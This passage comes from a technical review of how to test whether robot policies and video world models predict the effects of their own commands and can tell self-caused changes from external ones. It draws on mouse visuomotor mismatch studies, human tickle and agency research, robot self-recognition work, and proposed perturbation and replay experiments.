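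A policy could pass all these tests without representing where the cup will be. It might have learned a rule that maps each combination of image and committed actions directly to the right grasp. Changing the instruction after the same sweep would help test for this. If the policy aims correctly whether it is told to grasp the cup, push it back or put a lid on it, a shared prediction of the cup's position becomes a more plausible explanation than a separate rule for each task.

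## Measuring surprise when feedback is perturbed

In the delay test, a policy has to act before new feedback arrives. A researcher can also let the feedback arrive but alter it, for instance by secretly fixing the cup to the table. If the policy had predicted that the cup would slide, an image of the cup standing still should affect the policy differently than if it had predicted nothing.

### Two ways to define surprise

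For a system that assigns probabilities to observations,

surprise = −log p(received observation | history, action).

With natural logarithms, an outcome the system considered 90% likely has a surprise of 0.1, and one it considered 1% likely has a surprise of 4.6.

Many video models output a single predicted embedding and no probabilities. For these, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the usual measure as a distance,

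surprise = distance(predicted embedding, embedding of the received frames),

where the model computes its prediction from earlier frames and, if it accepts one, an action.

The two measures can disagree because a distance ignores how confident the prediction was. If the system's uncertainty about the cup's position follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

−log p = error² / (2σ²) + log σ + a constant.

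Suppose the system predicts that the cup will slide 3 cm and it slides 5 cm. The distance is 2 cm whatever σ is. Without its constant term, −log p is 7.3 if σ is 0.5 cm, but 1.2 if σ is 2 cm. A large distance may therefore mean only that the scene was hard to predict.

### Policies that output no prediction

OpenVLA and π0 can't compare an image with an earlier prediction, because they keep nothing from one control step to the next. For a policy that has a memory but outputs only actions, three kinds of response can stand in for an explicit error:

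- A change in hidden states. The researcher runs two simulator branches from the same saved state, alters the feedback in one of them, and measures how far apart the hidden states are afterwards.
- A change in action uncertainty. If the policy outputs action tokens, this is the entropy of the token probabilities, −Σ p log p. It is 0 when one bin is certain and about 5.5 when all 256 bins are equally likely. For a flow-matching policy, it is the spread of the chunks generated from different starting noise.
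- Disagreement between successive action chunks. If a chunk contains ten steps and the policy computes a new one after four, the last six steps of the old chunk overlap with the new one. A policy that has just met an immovable cup might replace six steps forward with six steps back.

The policy's hidden states, its uncertainty, and the disagreement between its action chunks can all change for reasons unrelated to prediction. Any new image alters the hidden states. Uncertainty also rises when two routes around an obstacle are equally good, and two chunks can disagree because they started from different noise. The size of a response therefore reveals little about prediction until the researcher compares it across well-chosen conditions.

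A prediction error belongs to the policy only if the policy's later hidden states or commands respond to it. If the policy has no explicit error, a researcher can compute one with a probe by decoding where the cup will be in a second, waiting, and subtracting that position from the true one. But the researcher's software does this subtraction, and a result of 4 cm may have no effect on the policy. Similarly, a researcher can score DreamZero's generated video against the real frames even though DreamZero's own software discards the video.

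### Stopping the world for a running mouse

Neurons don't output their predictions either, so neuroscientists rely on similar comparisons. In 2012, Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener published recordings from the visual cortex of mice running on the spot. In this kind of experiment, the mouse's running moves the walls of a virtual tunnel past it on a screen, an arrangement called closed loop. Occasionally the walls stop briefly while the mouse keeps running. Some neurons responded to these halts with a surge of activity. When the researchers played the same halts to a stationary mouse, the responses were smaller. The playback is a replay control, because it repeats recorded sensations without their link to the animal's current actions.

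A forward model that predicts the walls' movement from the mouse's running would explain the difference. According to the review *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, further work found that these neurons' activity scaled with how much faster the mouse ran than the walls moved.

Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, proposed a simpler explanation. Some visual neurons prefer still or slowly moving patterns, and running generally amplifies visual responses. A neuron with both properties would respond strongly when the pattern halted while the mouse was running, and weakly when it halted while the mouse was at rest, without any prediction.

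To test this, they showed mice striped patterns that drifted at a constant speed whatever the mouse did. In a random quarter of the trials, the stripes stopped for one second. Of 1,019 neurons, 60% responded reliably to the halts, and the responses were larger when the mice were running. The direction of drift made no difference to the overall response, although a mouse running forwards should predict only flow from front to back. Neurons that became more active during halts mostly preferred still patterns anyway.

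Earlier studies had counted a neuron as a mismatch neuron if its activity rose when the visual motion halted and the rise was at least twice as large during running as at rest. Of the neurons Muzzu and Saleem recorded, 13% met this criterion, even though running had no effect on the stripes. Earlier estimates ranged from 5% to 39%.

The trouble was that the 2012 comparison changed two things at once: whether the mouse was running, and whether its running moved the walls. In a later exchange, Muzzu and Saleem (2023), in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, separated these with three conditions:

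| Condition | Mouse | Walls |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | Running | Move with the mouse |
| Replay while running | Running | Follow a recording |
| Replay at rest | Standing still | Follow a recording |

The response to a halt then splits into two parts:

effect of coupling = closed loop − replay while running

effect of running = replay while running − replay at rest

The original comparison, between closed loop and replay at rest, measures the combined effect of movement and of coupling between movement and feedback. Only the effect of coupling is evidence of a prediction based on the animal's own movement.

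Keller's group responded to the 2021 paper by reanalysing recordings from mice reared in the dark. One group of mice had spent six two-hour sessions in closed loop, and their visual cortex responded more to closed-loop halts than to replayed halts during running. The other group had experienced only walls that moved independently of their running, and their visual cortex responded about equally to both kinds of halt. Muzzu and Saleem find the first group's result convincing, but point out that the old comparison would have wrongly shown mismatch responses in the second group too. They add that nobody had yet tested individual neurons or normally reared mice this way.

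The contrast between the groups suggests that mice learn how running moves the scene. Widmer (2022) similarly reports that mice raised without a link between movement and vision lack mismatch responses, which emerge after the mice first experience such a link.

Jordan and Keller (2023), in *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex*, included the missing condition. They recorded from fibres of the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem structure that releases noradrenaline across the cortex. The fibres responded more to closed-loop halts than to identical replayed halts during running. Their response to replayed halts at rest was negative, so amplifying it could not have produced the closed-loop response. The closed-loop response also grew steadily with running speed, and therefore with the gap between expected and actual flow. The fibres also responded when the walls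 suddenly began to move past a resting mouse. The size of the gap, regardless of its direction, best explained their activity. This is good evidence for a prediction error, though in different cells from those in dispute.

*Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller, August 2026) reports a human version of this experiment. Participants wearing virtual-reality headsets walked around a corridor, and every 10 to 15 seconds the scene froze for half a second. One participant described the effect as "The world suddenly flew forward!" Electrodes over the back of the head recorded a strong response that peaked 180 milliseconds after each freeze. The response was much smaller when participants sat and watched a replay.

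The seated replay again removes both walking and the coupling. Solyga and colleagues therefore also measured the response to the end of each halt, when the scene jumped to the participant's true position. This response was similar in both conditions, which is evidence against walking amplifying responses in general. The result also held in a separate group who watched the replay first.

A reviewer still doubted that the experiment had isolated predictions based on movement. People can predict how a steadily moving scene will continue without using their own steps, and those who sat first had watched someone else's walk, so what they saw while sitting didn't match what they later saw while walking. Solyga and colleagues replied that a prediction error is the most likely explanation but not the only possible one.

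Such responses can also be easy to miss. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* found no measurable population response in the auditory cortex when visual flow stopped. In *Layer-specific integration of locomotion and sensory information in mouse barrel cortex*, mice ran while a texture moved past their whiskers. When the texture stopped, activity rose in only 4.5% of the neurons recorded in the upper layers and fell in 12.4%. Averaging over a whole layer of a robot policy could likewise hide a response in a few units. Researchers should also check units that encode the image poorly, because *Experience shapes chandelier cell function and structure in the visual cortex* found stronger mismatch responses in neurons that responded little to visual stimuli.

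### Perturbing a robot's feedback

The closest robotic equivalent to running faster than the walls move is a change in motor gain, the ratio of actual to commanded movement. At a gain of 0.5, a command to move 4 cm moves the arm 2 cm. If the policy has learned a gain of 1, it should predict that the arm, and a cup in front of it, will be 2 cm further along than they are.

Delaying the camera images breaks the match between frames and commands but leaves each frame ordinary and the frames in their usual order. The delay should start while the arm is at rest, because starting it during movement would briefly freeze the picture, and the policy may respond to the freeze. The joint readings need the same delay. If they arrived on time, the policy could detect that the camera disagrees with the joints without using its commands.

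Keeping an object from moving tests predictions about the scene more directly. In a simulator, the researcher can fix the cup in place without changing its appearance. On a real table, a hidden magnet would do the same.

For the replay control, the researcher records the images and joint readings from an ordinary episode, then replays them to the policy while ignoring its commands. If the policy still responds to the recorded perturbation, that response cannot depend on its current actions having caused the perturbation.

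However, a replay breaks the coupling between movement and feedback from the beginning. Suppose a mouse runs at 20 cm per second while the replayed walls move at 40. The two speeds differ by 20 cm per second both before and after the walls halt, so even a perfect error detector would have no change in error to detect. A robot policy may similarly receive many frames that don't match its commands before the perturbation. It is therefore better to leave the episode unaltered until the last command.

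The policy must also receive its past commands, or its response can show at most a forecast from past frames and joint readings.

### The same frames after different commands

The most informative design shows the policy identical frames after different commands. Suppose the gripper is touching the cup. From one saved state, the researcher commands either a 2 cm push or no movement. Whatever happens, the software then gives the policy one of two recordings, in which the arm and cup have both moved 2 cm or both stayed still. The joint readings come from the same recording as the frames, so for each recording, the two conditions differ only in the command entered into the policy's history. The unmoved cup is unexpected after a push command and expected after a command to hold still, and the reverse is true of the moved cup.

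The following numbers are invented. They give the average change in the policy's hidden states, in arbitrary units.

| Command | Arm and cup moved | Arm and cup unmoved |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Hold still | 1.1 | 5.0 |

A researcher who tested only pushes would see the response triple when the cup failed to move, and might conclude that the policy had expected it to slide. But the response rises by almost as much after a command to hold still, when an unmoved cup is exactly what the policy should expect. The part that depends on the combination of command and image is

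interaction = (6.0 − 2.0) − (5.0 − 1.1) = 0.1.

With 100 independent trials in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of 1.0 within each, the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 1.0² / 100) = 0.2, so an interaction of 0.1 is indistinguishable from zero. The policy was responding to novelty, perhaps because the demonstrators rarely paused and scenes in which nothing moves were therefore rare in training.

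Something similar happens in a real video model, V-JEPA 2. Its prediction error rose on average when Hristov and colleagues replaced clips with copies of a single frame, even though a static clip is simpler than a moving one. The encoder had access to the frames being predicted, so the test did not measure ordinary forecasting error. Still, the result shows why a frozen scene cannot serve as a neutral comparison.

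An interaction above zero can come from amplification alone, without any prediction. Suppose the responses after a command to hold still were 1 for the moved cup and 3 for the unmoved one, and that any push command doubled them to 2 and 6. The interaction would be (6 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 2. Running can imitate a mismatch response in mice for the same reason. A forward model should produce a reversal, which amplification cannot. The unmoved cup should cause the larger response after a push, and the moved cup should cause the larger response after a command to hold still.

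Varying the motor gain gives a graded version of the test. In each row below, the arm and cup move 2 cm, so the policy receives the same frames and joint readings.

| Commanded movement | Motor gain | Gap between expected and received movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 2 | 1 cm too far |
| 2 cm | 1 | None |
| 3 cm | 2/3 | 1 cm short |
| 4 cm | 1/2 | 2 cm short |

A policy that responds only to the images gives the same response in every row. If larger commands merely amplify a policy's response, the response rises steadily from top to bottom. If the policy responds to the size of the prediction error, as the mouse's locus coeruleus does, its response is smallest for the 2 cm command and grows for both smaller and larger commands.

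Hristov and colleagues ran part of this design on three world models that take actions as input. They kept the observed frames fixed and supplied the correct action, no movement or a reversed action, using 256 episodes for each model or task. Wrong actions raised the prediction error in all three models, so the error depended on the action. The error also rose when they changed colours without changing the simulated state. A reversed action might raise the error because it is so unusual in the scene that the model predicts badly whatever follows. Adding the frames that really follow the reversed action would settle this, because a forward model given that action should predict those frames with less error than the original ones.

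### Surprise at impossible events

Most published studies of surprise in video models vary the physics rather than the action. They use the violation-of-expectation method from developmental psychology, in which researchers show infants a possible and an impossible version of an event and measure, for example, how long the infants look at each.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a video. In the test, it predicted upcoming frames from earlier ones, and the researchers used the distance between the predicted embeddings and those of the actual frames to pick the impossible video in each pair. This picked the correct video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP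 and 62% on InfLevel, compared with 50% for guessing on all three. A pixel-prediction model and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks.

V-JEPA did well when objects vanished or changed shape. On GRASP, it did not significantly outperform untrained networks at detecting violations of solidity or faulty collisions, the interactions that matter most for a robot pushing a cup.

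*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that pass out of sight. Each scene has four videos. For example, a ball might roll straight on or change course, with or without a brick in its way, so each path is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. A model therefore can't succeed just by assigning more surprise to one kind of motion. The held-out videos have no published answers.

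| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| Humans | Not reported | 92.4% |

Results from 2026 are only a little higher, and they come from probes trained on labelled videos, not from the models' own prediction errors. Hristov and colleagues reached 57.9% with a probe on a large version of V-JEPA 2. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on video generators and video encoders scored between about 55% and 68%, depending on the model and the physical principle.

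A crossed experiment by Hristov and colleagues shows how simply comparing possible and impossible events can mislead. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each setting it either stopped at platform height or fell through. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. This looked like a correct response over the opening, where stopping was impossible, but over the platform the possible event had the larger error. The error followed the visible motion, much as the invented policy's response followed stillness. The researchers also tried to detect impossible events with a fixed threshold set on other scenes, but it flagged about 69% of the possible events too.

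Averaging the error over a whole video can also hide where the error came from. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible, then compared the error there with the error over all the predicted frames. For a V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on video from infants' head cameras, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, only the overall error was higher for the impossible video, so something other than the violation produced the correct answer. For a robot, the error should likewise come from the part of the image that contains the cup.

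These scores, however good, don't show that a system can predict the effects of its own actions. Garrido and colleagues state that V-JEPA cannot take an action into account and predicts "only as an observer". Its error for a cup that sinks through a table is the same whichever command the robot has just sent. If someone halves the robot's motor gain, the arm moves more slowly than commanded but still obeys the laws of physics, so an observer without access to the commands has no basis for treating the motion as unusual.

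Giving a model an action input doesn't by itself close this gap. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one of the world models that Hristov and colleagues tested. In three simulated environments, the model's prediction error rose when an object jumped to a random place. But no command makes an object jump like that, so a forecast that ignored actions would be enough to produce the same result.

### What failure detectors respond to

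Engineers have a practical reason to measure something like surprise, since a robot that notices it is failing can stop or ask for help. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads a VLA's internal features and outputs one number for the likelihood of failure. The detector learned from successful and failed attempts and was tested with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on tasks left out of its training. *SAFE* reports better failure detection than the methods it was compared with, and concludes that the features carry information about success and failure that is shared across tasks.

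OpenVLA and π0 have no memory, so that information has to come from the current inputs rather than from a failed prediction about the last command. A detector that records successive steps could show that a push has had no effect, but the detector would then be making the comparison instead of the policy.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which needs no examples of failure. It learns what successful attempts look like and raises an alarm when a score leaves its normal range. One of its scores, logpZO, estimates how typical an observation is of successful attempts. Another, RND, trains a network to copy the outputs of a random network on familiar data, so large copying errors indicate unfamiliar inputs. STAC, an older method used for comparison, measures how much successive action chunks disagree. In simulation, the best balanced accuracy averaged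 about 76% across FAIL-Detect's scores. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing would give 50%.

Scores for unfamiliar inputs do not distinguish unexpected feedback from an unfamiliar scene. A new tablecloth may raise them even though the cup slides as it should. If the cup fails to slide, the scene may still look familiar, because every episode begins with an unmoved cup. STAC comes closer to measuring the policy's own response, because the policy has to change its plan for the score to rise. But the policy would also change its plan if someone moved the target, or if it switched between two equally good routes.

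The test with identical frames also applies to detectors. If a detector's inputs contain no information about the previous command, its score for an unmoved cup will be the same after a push as after a command to hold still. If the detector does receive the command, directly or through the policy's hidden states, the researcher can check whether the order of the scores reverses. Even a reversal would not show whether the policy can work out what caused the mismatch, such as a weak motor or a hand holding the cup.

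## Telling self-caused from external changes

The right response to a mismatch depends on its cause. If a cup slides 5 cm when the policy predicted 3 cm, the table may be slippery, or someone may have nudged the cup. If the table is slippery, the whole slide is self-caused, and the policy should push more gently next time. If someone nudged the cup, the extra 2 cm is external, and the policy can use the same push again.

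### Subtracting the expected effect

The simplest way to separate the two kinds of change is to subtract one from the other:

external change = received change − predicted change.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's efference copy serves this purpose in the fly. The subtraction fails when the forward model is wrong or when an outside event happens to match the prediction:

| What happens | Predicted | Received | Remainder | True external change |
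|---|---|---|---|---|
| The push works as expected | 3 cm | 3 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Somebody adds a nudge | 3 cm | 5 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| The table is unexpectedly slippery | 3 cm | 5 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| The gripper stops just short of the cup, and somebody slides it | 3 cm | 3 cm | 0 cm | 3 cm |

A match is therefore evidence about the cause and doesn't settle it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* describes the core computation as a form of causal inference, which one can write as

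odds of own push = odds before × p(match | own push) / p(match | outside event).

Suppose the robot's push causes 19 in 20 of the cup movements that occur during a push. Suppose also that movements caused by the push match the prediction 90% of the time, and movements caused by outside events match it 10% of the time. A match then raises the odds that the push caused the movement from 19 to 1 to 171 to 1. If somebody deliberately imitates the robot's pushes, movements caused by outside events also match 90% of the time, so a match leaves the odds at 19 to 1.

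### Touching oneself

The best-known human evidence comes from a 1971 tickling experiment by Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues, which *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* summarises. Participants moved a tickling device themselves, had their hand carried along by it, or let another person tickle them with it. The tickling was least effective when participants moved the device themselves, more effective when their hand was carried along, and most effective when another person did it. Participants whose hand was carried along felt it move but sent no command, so both the command and the feedback from the moving hand seem to weaken the tickle.

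From 1998 onwards, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert, Chris Frith and others compared self-produced touches with touches from outside. According to *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, people rated the self-produced touches as less intense, less pleasant and less ticklish, and activity in the cerebellum and thalamus was lower. Neuroscientists call this effect sensory attenuation. It also appears when people have to reproduce a force they have just felt. They press harder when pressing directly on themselves than when operating a robot that does the pressing, presumably because the direct press feels weaker.

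The usual explanation for why people can't tickle themselves, set out in the 2025 review *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, is that the brain predicts the touch from the motor command and cancels it, leaving touches from outside at full strength. But *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that when people touched themselves while somebody else was tickling them, the other person's tickling also felt weaker, and they took longer to laugh or cry out. This fits the usual explanation badly, because a precise prediction of one's own touch should leave the other person's touch fully ticklish. The paper instead proposes a more general inhibition during self-touch.

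If a robot policy's hidden states respond less to a sliding block while the arm is pushing it, the policy may have predicted the slide, or arm movement may dampen every visual response. A researcher can test this by moving an unrelated block at the same time. General damping would weaken the response to both blocks, whereas prediction would weaken only the response to the block the arm is pushing.

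### Finding the object one controls

Psychologists also study self-attribution with several moving objects on a screen, one of which the participant partly controls. In a version Wen Wen and Patrick Haggard published in 2018, people searched for a target among circles that moved when they moved a computer mouse. The experimenters varied how reliably one circle followed the mouse, from never to always. *Perception and control* set the level of control by mixing live mouse movements with recorded ones. It measured separately how well people detect gaining and losing control, and found that the two abilities relate differently to motor learning.

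A simulator version for a policy could show four identical blocks sliding over a table. Three follow recordings, and the fourth moves at

displayed velocity = c × live velocity + (1 − c) × recorded velocity,

where c is the level of control, from 0 to 1. The simulator should leave the arm out of the picture. Otherwise one could find the right block by comparing it with the visible arm.

Mixing could reveal which block is controlled by making it move less than the others. If the live and recorded velocities are independent and equally variable, their average at c = 0.5 has a standard deviation only 71% as large as either's. To remove this clue, each of the other three blocks can follow a mix of two different recordings in the same proportions.

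The correlation between the live and displayed velocities is then

c / √(c² + (1 − c)²),

which is 0.71 at c = 0.5 and 0.24 at c = 0.2. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.24 from zero takes about 70 independent movements. A policy with a short memory therefore can't find a weakly controlled block, however good its forward model is. π0.7 receives at most six past frames, with five intervals between them, so only strong control would be detectable.

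The policy also has to move in varied ways. People wiggle the mouse to find out what they control, but training on demonstrations doesn't encourage a policy to do this, so the researcher may have to add random noise to its commands. The researcher can then train a probe on the hidden states to identify the controlled block, where chance accuracy is 25%. One could instead train the policy to steer its own block to a mark, but success would show that the policy can learn to find the block, not that it already could before this training.

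### The two-block experiment

A physical task is closer to what robot policies normally do. Two identical blocks stand on a table. The gripper pushes one, and a magnet under the table moves the other along a path recorded from an earlier push. The paths, speeds and starting times match, and the pushed block is on the left in half the trials.

To label the movements, the researcher can use simulator branches:

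self-caused movement = movement with the command − movement when the arm is told to hold still.

If the pushed block moves 4 cm with the command and stays put without it, the self-caused movement is 4 cm. The block on the magnet moves 4 cm either way, so its self-caused movement is 4 − 4 = 0 cm. The definition fails when the gripper and the magnet push the same block together and either alone would have moved it the same distance. Removing the command then changes nothing, so the formula gives zero even though the gripper was pushing hard. Such trials have no agreed right answer, so researchers should leave them out or report them separately.

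The basic experiment is too easy, because anyone watching the video can see which block the gripper is touching. Two further setups make contact misleading:

| Setup | Self-caused version | External version | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | The gripper pushes a block | A magnet moves the other block along the same path | Contact, which the video shows |
| Grasped block | After a command to move right, the arm carries the block to the right | After a command to move left, a strong magnet drags the block and the arm to the right | The command |
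| Distant block | The gripper pushes a lever, and a hidden rod moves a block at the far end of the table | The rod is disconnected, and a magnet moves the block when the lever moves | Whether larger pushes move the block further, over several attempts |

The grasped block is the counterpart of Weiskrantz's passive condition. The arm's motors must be weak enough for the magnet to overpower them, and equally weak in both versions, so that the images and joint readings are the same. A force sensor would detect the motors and magnet pulling against each other, so the policy should not receive its readings. The movement is self-caused only if it matches the command's direction. If all four combinations of command and movement are equally common, this is the exclusive-or problem again, with the same 75% limit for a linear probe.

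None of the policies compared earlier receives a record of its past commands, so each would need retraining for this setup. The committed actions that π0.7 receives often belong to the same chunk as the command that preceded the image, so π0.7 might appear not to need retraining. To avoid this confound, the researcher should vary the committed actions independently of the earlier command.

A policy cannot tell from a single push whether it moved the distant block, so it needs a memory of several pushes. Suppose the gripper moves the lever by 2, 4 and 3 cm in three pushes. A block connected to the lever also moves by 2, 4 and 3 cm, whereas a block driven by a magnet that replays a recording might move by 4, 2 and 3 cm.

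In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control* (Caspar, Desantis and colleagues, 2016), people learned that each of two finger movements produced a particular tone. Later, their movements triggered a robot hand as well as a tone. The action and the expected tone seemed closer together in time, a common indirect measure of agency, only when the robot hand moved the matching finger. People apparently keep track of the steps between an action and its outcome. To test whether the policy does too, the researcher could make a visible part of the linkage move the wrong way while the block still ends up in the right place. A policy that has only learned which outcomes follow its pushes would not respond to this change.

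### What to read and what to watch for

The most direct quantity to decode is each block's self-caused movement, as the simulator branches define it. The researcher should train the probe on some setups and test it on another, because a probe that relies on contact will do well with two blocks but wrongly count a dragged block's movement as self-caused. The comparison with untrained copies of the policy applies here too.

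The other essential comparison is a classifier that receives only the video and is trained and tested on the same frames and trials as the probe. With two blocks, this classifier may well be nearly perfect, and then an equal score from the policy's hidden states is little evidence of self-attribution. With the grasped block, it can only perform at chance. With the distant block, it can compare the visible lever with the block over several attempts, so the researcher has to hide the lever and the arm from the camera to make the task depend on the policy's own information.

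An existing robot agent has a component much like this classifier. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) prints the instructions for this component, a model that lists the visible changes between images. The developers withhold the robot's intended command from the model and instruct it not to assume that an action succeeded. This should make its list more trustworthy, but only the planner that receives the list can judge what caused the changes.

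The clearest behavioural sign of what a policy attributes a change to is what it does next. Suppose it pushes a block that should move 5 cm, but the block ends up 7 cm away. In one version, the table is slippery and the block travels the whole distance during the push. In the other, the block stops at 5 cm, and a second later a magnet moves it another 2 cm. The researcher then puts the block back and asks for another 5 cm push on the same table.

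| How the policy treats the extra 2 cm | Next push |
|---|---|
| As an effect of its own push | Aims for 5 × 5/7 ≈ 3.6 cm |
| As an outside event | Aims for 5 cm |
| As an error to reduce, whatever the cause | Aims for about 3.6 cm in both versions |

A policy that distinguishes the causes should shorten its push only after the slippery version. Because its weights stay fixed, the policy needs a memory that spans both pushes. Repeating the test with the grasped block would show whether the adjustment depends on the command or only on the timing visible in the video.

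### Robots that recognise their own bodies

Since the 2000s, roboticists have built robots for a related task. Most of these robots identify their own bodies in images but do not attribute events to their actions. *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"* (Gold and Scassellati, 2007) describes a small humanoid, Nico, whose software compared three explanations for each object in view: that the object is inanimate and any motion is noise, that its motion follows from Nico's motors, or that it belongs to another agent whose motors Nico can't observe.

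The "self" explanation multiplies one probability per frame:

p(motion so far | self) = Π p(object moves or not | motors running or not).

The robot Nico watched its own arm for four minutes, starting from probability estimates of 0.5. It learned that the arm appeared to move in 73% of frames when the motors were running and 11% when they weren't. Inanimate objects appeared to move in 2% of frames. Each frame in which an object moves while the motors are running therefore multiplies the odds of "self" over "inanimate" by 0.73 / 0.02 = 36.5. These odds began at 1 to 8, so two such frames raise them to about 167 to 1. If the object keeps moving while the motors rest, "other agent" becomes the most probable explanation, because the movement can be explained by inferring that someone else's motors are running.

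Gold and Scassellati repeated the procedure 20 times. Each time, Nico classified its mirror image as "self" after a single arm movement and classified the experimenter as another agent. They concluded that recognising oneself in a mirror need not involve social understanding. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati called the method "this dumb simple algorithm". It uses only whether something moves, not where or how far, so it would wrongly classify a block as "self" if a magnet moved the block whenever Nico's motors ran. It could also classify a block that Nico was pushing as "self", because it has no separate category for things that the robot moves.

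Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, gave a robot a learned forward model. The robot waved its arm in front of a mirror, with random pauses, and in up to 20 seconds learned to predict where its hand would appear from its joint angles. A separate classifier, trained beforehand, estimated whether the visible motion was the kind that the current command produces. After each frame, the software updated

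evidence for self = previous evidence + log p(hand position | joint angles) + log p(motion fits the command).

The robot recognised itself in all 100 mirror trials, from ten positions. When it faced a similar robot making the same movements at different times, it could not learn to predict the other robot's hand, and correctly rejected that robot in all 100 trials. It also rejected a person who tried to copy it. Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would mistake a perfectly synchronised partner for itself, just as the subtraction fails for a perfectly timed outside push. An earlier system, in Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng's *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies*, combined vision, touch and joint readings to distinguish sources in the robot's body from those outside it while the robot handled objects.

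The most accurate recent system uses joint readings rather than commands. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to match joint readings with outlines of bodies in a camera image, without labels showing which outline was the robot's. The training relied on the fact that the current joint readings should fit one of the outlines in the current frame but probably none in a frame from another time. The network picked the right body in 99.7% of scenes with a human and 99.5% of simulated scenes with an identical robot. Given the same joint angles and images from the identical-robot scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 62% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

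If somebody lifted this robot's arm, the joint readings would still fit the image, and the network would correctly identify the arm as the robot's own, even though the robot didn't cause the movement. Identifying the robot's body therefore doesn't establish who moved it, and the same question arises with the grasped block.

### Learning what can be controlled

Another approach is to train networks to represent only the parts of a scene that an agent can affect. In a popular method, which Pathak and colleagues used in 2017, a network learns to infer the action from the observations just before and after it. This trains the network to represent features that help it infer the action, such as the position of the arm. The network can ignore a television in the background because it doesn't help with this task.

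Learning to infer the action from a single step is not always enough for a network to tell positions apart. Suppose an arm moves left or right along nine positions, which the network labels A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C. A step to the right changes the label from A to B, B to C or C to A, and a step to the left does the reverse. If the arm is blocked at either end, the label stays the same, but the action is still clear because the label is A at the left end and C at the right. The network can therefore infer every action correctly while confusing positions three places apart.

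Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, fix this by looking further ahead. Their method, AC-State, minimises

−log p(action now | code now, code k steps later)

for various k, while limiting how much information the code can hold. From the fourth position, three steps right and three steps left both lead from A to A. Since their first actions differ, the network has to give these positions different codes. The limit on information removes whatever doesn't help.

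Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real arm that moved between nine positions near a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys. AC-State recovered the nine positions exactly. The one-step method merged three positions that were far apart, as expected from the theory, and an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the image, merged positions that looked alike. AC-State's guarantee applies only to a finite set of controllable states with predictable transitions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. Lamb and colleagues note that this excludes continuous control and makes the method infeasible for arms with many joints.

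AC-State also assumes that the uncontrollable part of the world never affects the controllable part. The two-block experiment violates this assumption. The gripper could push either block, so a code for controllable things should include both positions. That code would change in the same way whether the gripper or the magnet moved a block. Knowing which features a robot can control is therefore not enough to identify what caused a particular change, just as knowing that a light responds to a switch is not enough to work out who switched it on this time.

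Conversely, a system could correctly attribute one movement to its command by comparing a prediction with an image, without having learned everything else it can move.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAG-WAM*, built a policy that separates the two kinds of change in advance. From the current image, one network predicts the future with a candidate action and the future without it, and scores both for the task. The difference

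gain = score with the action − score without it

shows whether the action improves on what would have happened anyway. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a cup towards a tray. An action that slows the cup may still end with the cup in the tray, but its gain is negative. Guo and colleagues used the gain in training and to revise weak actions before execution. The policy completed 74.2% of tasks on the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 71.5% for the best alternative they list.

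This comes close to the branching definition of a self-caused movement, applied to the future. But the calculation starts from the current image, so it doesn't show who moved the block a moment ago. Guo and colleagues' main results are success rates, which would not show whether the predicted future without the action is accurate. One could check that by running the no-action branch in a simulator.

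### The nearest tests on robot policies

As of December 2026, a limited search had found no published experiment that tests whether a VLA attributes a particular movement to its own command, though several recent benchmarks come close to doing so.

In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed mirrors around simulated tasks for five policies, including VLAs and world action models. Success rates, averaged over three mirror arrangements, fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. Some robots reached for reflected objects. For two policies, the researchers also replaced the mirrors with plain panels of the same shape. Between 50% and 88% of the failures that occurred only with mirrors involved no contact with the mirror or panel, so collisions can't explain all of them.

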